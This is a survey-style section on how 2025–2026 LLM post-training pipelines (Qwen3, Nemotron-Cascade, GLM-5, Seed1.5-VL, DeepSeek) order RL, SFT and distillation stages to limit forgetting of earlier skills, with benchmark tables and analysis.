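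## Developers' pipelines in 2025 and 2026: separate stages, one merged stage, or distillation between stages

Developers of general assistants now train models in much longer sequences of stages than researchers used when testing these remedies. A single pipeline may teach a model to reason, follow formatting instructions, please human judges, use software tools and repair code, with different data and a different reward for each. Hou and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure forgetting over the whole pipeline rather than at any one step.

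Several developers have described their pipelines in enough detail to compare how they protect skills the model has already learned. Some train one objective after another, some mix several objectives in one stage, and some distill checkpoints from earlier stages into the final model.

### Passing on answers instead of weights

ByteDance built Seed1.5-VL, a model that reads images and text, in four cycles. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes each cycle roughly as follows:

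1. Run SFT on example answers, including long worked reasoning.
2. Run reinforcement learning on a mixture of open-ended requests, which a reward model scores, and problems that software can check.
3. Collect new, harder prompts and have the latest model answer them.
4. Keep the answers that pass the software checks, filter out faults such as endless repetition, and add the rest to the SFT data for the next cycle.

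ByteDance had noticed that a stronger SFT model led to a stronger model after reinforcement learning, so it intended each cycle to supply a better starting point. The first cycle began with a small number of low-quality reasoning examples, which the base model had generated after being given a few hand-annotated ones.

The next SFT model is trained on the reinforcement-learned model's answers but apparently doesn't start from its weights. ByteDance doesn't say whether that SFT model starts from the pretrained model or the previous SFT model, so the cycles look like restarts but may not go all the way back to the pretrained model.

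ByteDance reports "consistent improvements" over the four cycles, but its account doesn't include a score for each cycle. It also found that the model's ordinary short answers improved significantly, even though reinforcement learning used only answers with long reasoning.

DeepSeek used a similar design for R1, which went through SFT and reinforcement learning twice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the examples for the second SFT step include selected answers from the model itself. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the model's reasoning, reports that this step "starts anew" from the base model, using about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. If so, R1's four steps are two rounds that each start from the base model, rather than four consecutive stages on the same weights.

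### What Qwen3 lost as it became more general

Alibaba trained its largest Qwen3 models in four stages, carrying the weights from each stage into the next. The first stage was SFT on worked solutions, and the second was reinforcement learning on 3,995 reasoning problems. The third used SFT to teach the model to answer with or without long reasoning ("thinking" and "non-thinking" modes). The last was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general task.

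The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter model after each of the last three stages. These are some of them, all in thinking mode:

| Test | After reasoning RL | After learning both modes | After general RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 |
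| MMLU-Redux (academic knowledge) | 91.4 | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 |
| CounterFactQA (questions with false premises) | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 |

The scores for mathematics and programming fell in both later stages, while the general scores rose by much more. Alibaba had tried to prevent these declines in the third stage by having the reasoning-trained model write new solutions to the first stage's problems, so that SFT would include examples of the model's own reasoning. The AIME score still fell by 1.9 points in that stage.

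The losses are small. The total drop of 2.4 points is worth less than one of AIME's 30 problems. The model attempted each problem 64 times, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of at most about 1.2 points. The total drop is therefore probably real, but the half-point drop in the last stage could easily be due to chance.

Alibaba's developers suspect that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised ability to handle hard problems, but they chose to accept this to make the model more versatile. Whether the later stages did harm therefore depends on the user's needs. A mathematician, for example, might prefer the second-stage checkpoint.

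### Nemotron-Cascade: one domain at a time

The most detailed record of a pipeline comes from Nvidia. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models from Alibaba's 8- and 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models and published scores after every stage. They began with SFT, then ran five stages of reinforcement learning: RLHF, instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming, and software repair. Each stage started from the previous stage's weights.

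Wang and colleagues call this Cascade RL and argue that it is "resistant to catastrophic forgetting". The table covers the 8-billion-parameter version that always reasons before answering.

| Test | SFT | RLHF | Instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 85.8 |
| IFEval | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 | 83.7 |
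| AIME 2025 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 | 81.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 30.2 | 33.3 | 32.4 | 32.5 | 33.3 | 38.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64.2 | 67.3 | 65.2 | 63.8 | 67.7 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.5 | 76.2 | 74.8 | 75.0 | 75.4 | 75.5 |

These results mostly support the claim. Across all 11 tests in Nvidia's stage tables, the finished model scored on average only 0.9 points below its best score at any stage. In the sequence of seven tasks that Lai and colleagues trained, the corresponding drop was 2.3 points for GRPO and 10.4 for SFT, though the tests were different. Nvidia's model also kept its scores even though Wang and colleagues used no KL penalty.

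There were two clear exceptions. RLHF cut the IFEval score by almost 21 points, and the ArenaHard score never returned to the level it had reached after RLHF. It finished 4.1 points below that level in this model, and 2.2 and 3.6 points below it in the other two models Nvidia trained.

Wang and colleagues attribute the IFEval loss to a conflict between rewards. The RLHF prompts resembled those in IFEval, but the reward model gave more weight to qualities that people like than to strict obedience to a word limit. This fits their general account, in which forgetting should occur under reinforcement learning when two stages reward different behaviour on similar prompts.

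The next stage more than reversed the loss, but it trained the skill directly, with constraints drawn partly from IFEval's own categories, so the recovery doesn't show whether the ability had survived RLHF. The model looked much worse than the SFT model at following instructions after RLHF and much better one stage later, which shows how misleading a test in the middle of a pipeline can be.

Instruction training could in turn have undone RLHF. A simple program can check whether a summary stays within 300 words, but it gives full marks to a bad summary of the right length. In early experiments, this kind of reward lowered the ArenaHard score. Wang and colleagues therefore changed the reward for an answer to

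$$r=\begin{cases}1+\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-z}} & \text{if the answer meets the constraints}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where z is the reward model's score, measured in standard deviations from the average of the group of answers to the same prompt. A summary of average quality within the limit earns 1.5, and one that is a standard deviation better earns 1.73. An excellent summary of 310 words earns nothing. With this reward, ArenaHard still fell in the instruction stage, but only by 3.6 points.

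The instruction stage also shortened the model's reasoning and made its answers less varied, which slightly lowered most of its mathematics and programming scores. Training on mathematics and then programming, with more randomness in the sampled answers, reversed this. A similar shortening might explain some of Qwen3's decline in its last stage, which included training on instruction following.

In an early experiment at Nvidia, leaving mathematics prompts in the RLHF data lowered the AIME 2025 score by about 2%, so Wang and colleagues removed them, along with competitive programming prompts. They also ordered the stages from general to specialised so that general training wouldn't overwrite specialised skills.

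A version that could answer with or without long reasoning finished with 80.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 81.4% for the reasoning-only version, and with 90.2% on IFEval, compared with 83.7%. Adding a second mode therefore doesn't have to reduce reasoning ability much. However, Wang and colleagues note that Alibaba later returned to separate models for the two modes, and that its dedicated reasoning models significantly outperformed the combined ones.

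The 11 tests leave out much of general capability. None covers translation or factual questions in other languages, and tool calling appears only in the comparison of finished models. Tool calling is also the only test in that comparison on which both of Nvidia's models scored below Alibaba's assistants built from the same base models (64.4 against 68.1 at 8 billion parameters, and 67.5 against 70.4 at 14 billion).

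### Mixing domains in one stage

The argument for a merged stage is that training should not go long without an update on each objective. Fernando and colleagues made much the same argument for combining SFT and DPO.

Seed1.5-VL's reinforcement learning works this way. Each batch mixes open-ended prompts, scored by a reward model, with checkable prompts, scored by software. The model writes one answer to each open-ended prompt and four or eight to each checkable one. Training applies a very small KL penalty to the open-ended prompts and none to the checkable ones. ByteDance used the penalty to discourage the model from exploiting the reward model, which is not a risk when software checks the answer.

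Zhipu AI, which had earlier developed ChatGLM, merged part of its pipeline for GLM-5. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a reasoning stage with a roughly even mix of mathematics, science, programming and problems that require tools. The developers report stable and significant gains in all four.

Mixing domains causes practical problems. Wang and colleagues point out that a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly, while testing code takes far longer, so the slowest part of a mixed batch delays the rest. Answer length also varies between domains, and a single set of training settings may not suit them all.

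Nvidia's next model used both merged and separate stages. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, combined science questions, tool calling and structured output in one stage of about 70 steps, because the answers were similar in length and took a similar time to check. They saw no decline on their benchmarks, and scores improved on MMLU-Pro and on tests of tool use and instruction following. But mixing other domains into training on long documents hurt performance on unrelated benchmarks, so they kept that stage separate. The effect of mixing therefore seems to depend on which domains a developer combines.

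A merged pipeline also needs a model that can occasionally do the combined task, since reinforcement learning otherwise has nothing to reward. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but needed a model that could call tools in the middle of its reasoning. The developers wrote system prompts that asked for both at once. The model did not do this reliably, but it did so often enough for reinforcement learning to build on.

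DeepSeek has since moved away from using mixed reinforcement learning to merge skills. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 instead combines the abilities of several expert models by distillation.

### Using earlier checkpoints as teachers

In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers, whereas in on-policy distillation the student writes the answers and the teacher only grades each token. Developers can use models from earlier stages of the same pipeline as teachers to restore skills that later stages have weakened.

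GLM-5's pipeline has SFT, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, for agent tasks and for general use. Its developers found that training for different objectives in sequence can lead to "cumulative degradation" of earlier abilities, so they added distillation as a final stage:

1. Take the final checkpoints of earlier stages as teachers and freeze them.
2. Draw prompts from the data that each teacher trained on, and mix them in suitable proportions.
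3. Have the current model, the student, write an answer to each prompt.
4. At each token of the answer, compare the probability that the teacher would have given it with the probability that the student gave it.
5. Make the token more likely if the teacher's probability is higher, and less likely if it is lower.

Nemotron-Cascade 2 uses nearly the same method. The training signal for token y_t, given the prompt and the answer so far (s_t), is

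$$a_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher would have given it 60%, the signal is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the two probabilities are swapped, the signal is about −1.10, and if they are equal, it is zero. The average of this signal over the student's answers is the negative of the reverse KL divergence from student to teacher, so training brings the student closer to the teacher on the kind of text the student writes.

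Distillation between stages gives a score for every token, whereas reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward gives one for the whole answer. It also protects more skills than the usual KL penalty, because each earlier stage supplies both a reference model and prompts to use with it. This protection doesn't extend to skills that belong to none of those stages.

Yang and colleagues added distillation in the middle of their pipeline. They write that a well-ordered cascade greatly reduces forgetting but "does not fully eliminate capability drift" as the number of training tasks grows. They used three checkpoints as teachers: the SFT model for mathematics, an RLHF-trained version of it for human preferences, and the model from the end of the mixed stage for the skills trained up to that point. Using the SFT model for mathematics suggests that the later stages had not improved the model's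 mathematics.

Distillation converged in only 40 to 50 steps. In a run on mathematics alone, it raised the AIME 2025 score from 89.9% to 92.0% in 30 steps, back to the teacher's level. GRPO reached 91.0% in 25 steps. The one-point gap between the methods is about a third of one problem, so it is weak evidence that distillation works better.

The difference is larger on ArenaHard v2, a newer set of difficult requests:

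| Training | Steps | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0 | 71.5 | 40.6 |
| RLHF | 100 | 81.7 | 68.6 |
| RLHF | 160 | 80.7 | 71.2 |
| Distillation | 52 | 85.5 | 71.0 |

Distillation matched RLHF on creative writing and beat it on hard prompts in 52 steps, a third as many as RLHF took. Those 52 steps don't include the RLHF that the teacher for human preferences had already been through, so the comparison is fair only for a developer who already has that teacher.

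The *Qwen3 Technical Report* makes a similar comparison for a small model learning from a larger one. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, reinforcement learning raised the AIME 2024 score from 55.0% to 67.6% and used 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% and used 1,800. With 64 attempts per problem, reinforcement learning left the share of solved problems at 90.0%, and distillation increased it to 93.3%. Alibaba concludes that distillation widened the range of solutions the model could find, but the test has only 30 problems, so the increase amounts to one problem. On AIME 2025, distillation again added one solved problem and reinforcement learning added none.

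Distillation has also restored general capability lost during specialised SFT. The *OpenOneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a Qwen3 model trained with SFT on recommendation tasks. On-policy distillation then brought its scores on most general benchmarks back to about the level of the original Qwen3. A final stage of reinforcement learning consistently improved its recommendations.

### What distillation may not restore

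A student model can learn from a teacher's grades only if its own answers are useful to grade. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tested this on four models with synthetic tasks. When the teacher had a skill that the student lacked, the share of exactly correct answers in training rose from near zero to over 95%. When the teacher had learned facts that the student hadn't, the share stayed at or below about 30%, because the teacher gave high probability to the right digits while the student spread its probability over candidates it couldn't distinguish.

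This suggests that distillation in a pipeline would restore weakened skills more easily than erased facts. A fact the student still retains but no longer gives in response to ordinary prompts might be easier to restore than one it never learned, because the right answer should still appear in some of its samples. The experiment did not test students that had forgotten something, so this is only an inference.

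The teachers' specialities may also limit what distillation achieves. None of Nemotron-Cascade 2's three teachers specialised in translation, and the finished model scored 84.1 on a test of translation from English, compared with 86.2 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which Nvidia had post-trained from the same base model. But Nemotron-Cascade 2 also scored 13 points higher on a multilingual exam, and the two recipes differ in many other ways, so the lower translation score may have nothing to do with the choice of teachers.

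*CARE-RL* (2026) proposes a way to protect what a model learned in earlier stages without using teacher models. After each stage, it subtracts the old weights from the new ones and finds the main directions of change in each layer. During later stages, it splits each proposed update into parts that agree with those directions, oppose them or are unrelated to them, and treats the three differently, to limit updates that would reverse earlier learning while leaving room for new skills. Like the KL penalty, the method protects only what it can measure, and the main directions of change from a mathematics stage contain little information about the knowledge that the model gained in pretraining.

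### How far the pipelines can be compared

The table lists each pipeline's training order, a reported change in scores and the developers' response. The scores before and after each arrow are from the start and end of the named stages.

| Model | Order of training | Reported change | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed1.5-VL | Four cycles of SFT and mixed RL | "Consistent improvements" | Feed the best answers into the next SFT |
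| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning SFT, reasoning RL, SFT for both modes, general RL | Last two stages: AIME 2024 83.8 → 81.4, IFEval 73.0 → 85.0 | Accept the loss |
| Nemotron-Cascade 8B | SFT, then RL in five separate stages | RLHF: IFEval 66.3 → 45.5; instruction stage: 45.5 → 83.3 | Train the lost skill next, with a combined reward |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT, instructions, mixed RL, distillation, RLHF, long documents, programming, software repair | Distillation: ArenaHard v2 hard prompts 71.5 → 85.5 | Distil from three earlier checkpoints |
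| GLM-5 | SFT, reasoning RL, agent RL, general RL, distillation | Cumulative loss of earlier abilities, described in words | Distil from earlier stages at the end |

None of these reports compares separate stages, a merged stage and distillation on the same model. The models differ in size, data and rewards, so the table can't show which arrangement best preserves general capability. Developers also choose which tests and checkpoints to report. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the small score changes between stages to the choice of checkpoint and variation between test runs.

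Even one developer's findings may not carry over to its next model. For the two-mode version of the first Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues got much worse results when they put instruction training before RLHF. For Nemotron-Cascade 2, Yang and colleagues put instruction training first, because RLHF now had a negligible effect on instruction following. They conclude that the best order depends on the model.

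Their RLHF stage had changed in several ways that could explain this. It used a reward model that reasons about two answers before scoring them, which is close to the solution Wang and colleagues had suggested. It also ran for about 30 steps with a KL penalty, while the earlier one had run for about 800 steps without one. Yang and colleagues didn't test these changes separately, so it is unclear why the conflict disappeared.

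Nvidia's published scores by stage also begin only after SFT, and Alibaba's only after reasoning training, so neither set shows how the first steps changed the base model. The scores are evidence about later stages, but they provide little evidence about whether one round leaves general capability intact.

Outsiders can fill some of these gaps because Nvidia released the intermediate checkpoints of its two-mode 8-billion-parameter model. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of how post-training affects cooperation between language models, follows seven checkpoints from the Qwen3 base model to the end of software-repair training. Other researchers could run the tests that Nvidia left out, such as translation, rhyme and calibration, on the same seven checkpoints and count the questions the model got right before each stage and wrong after it.
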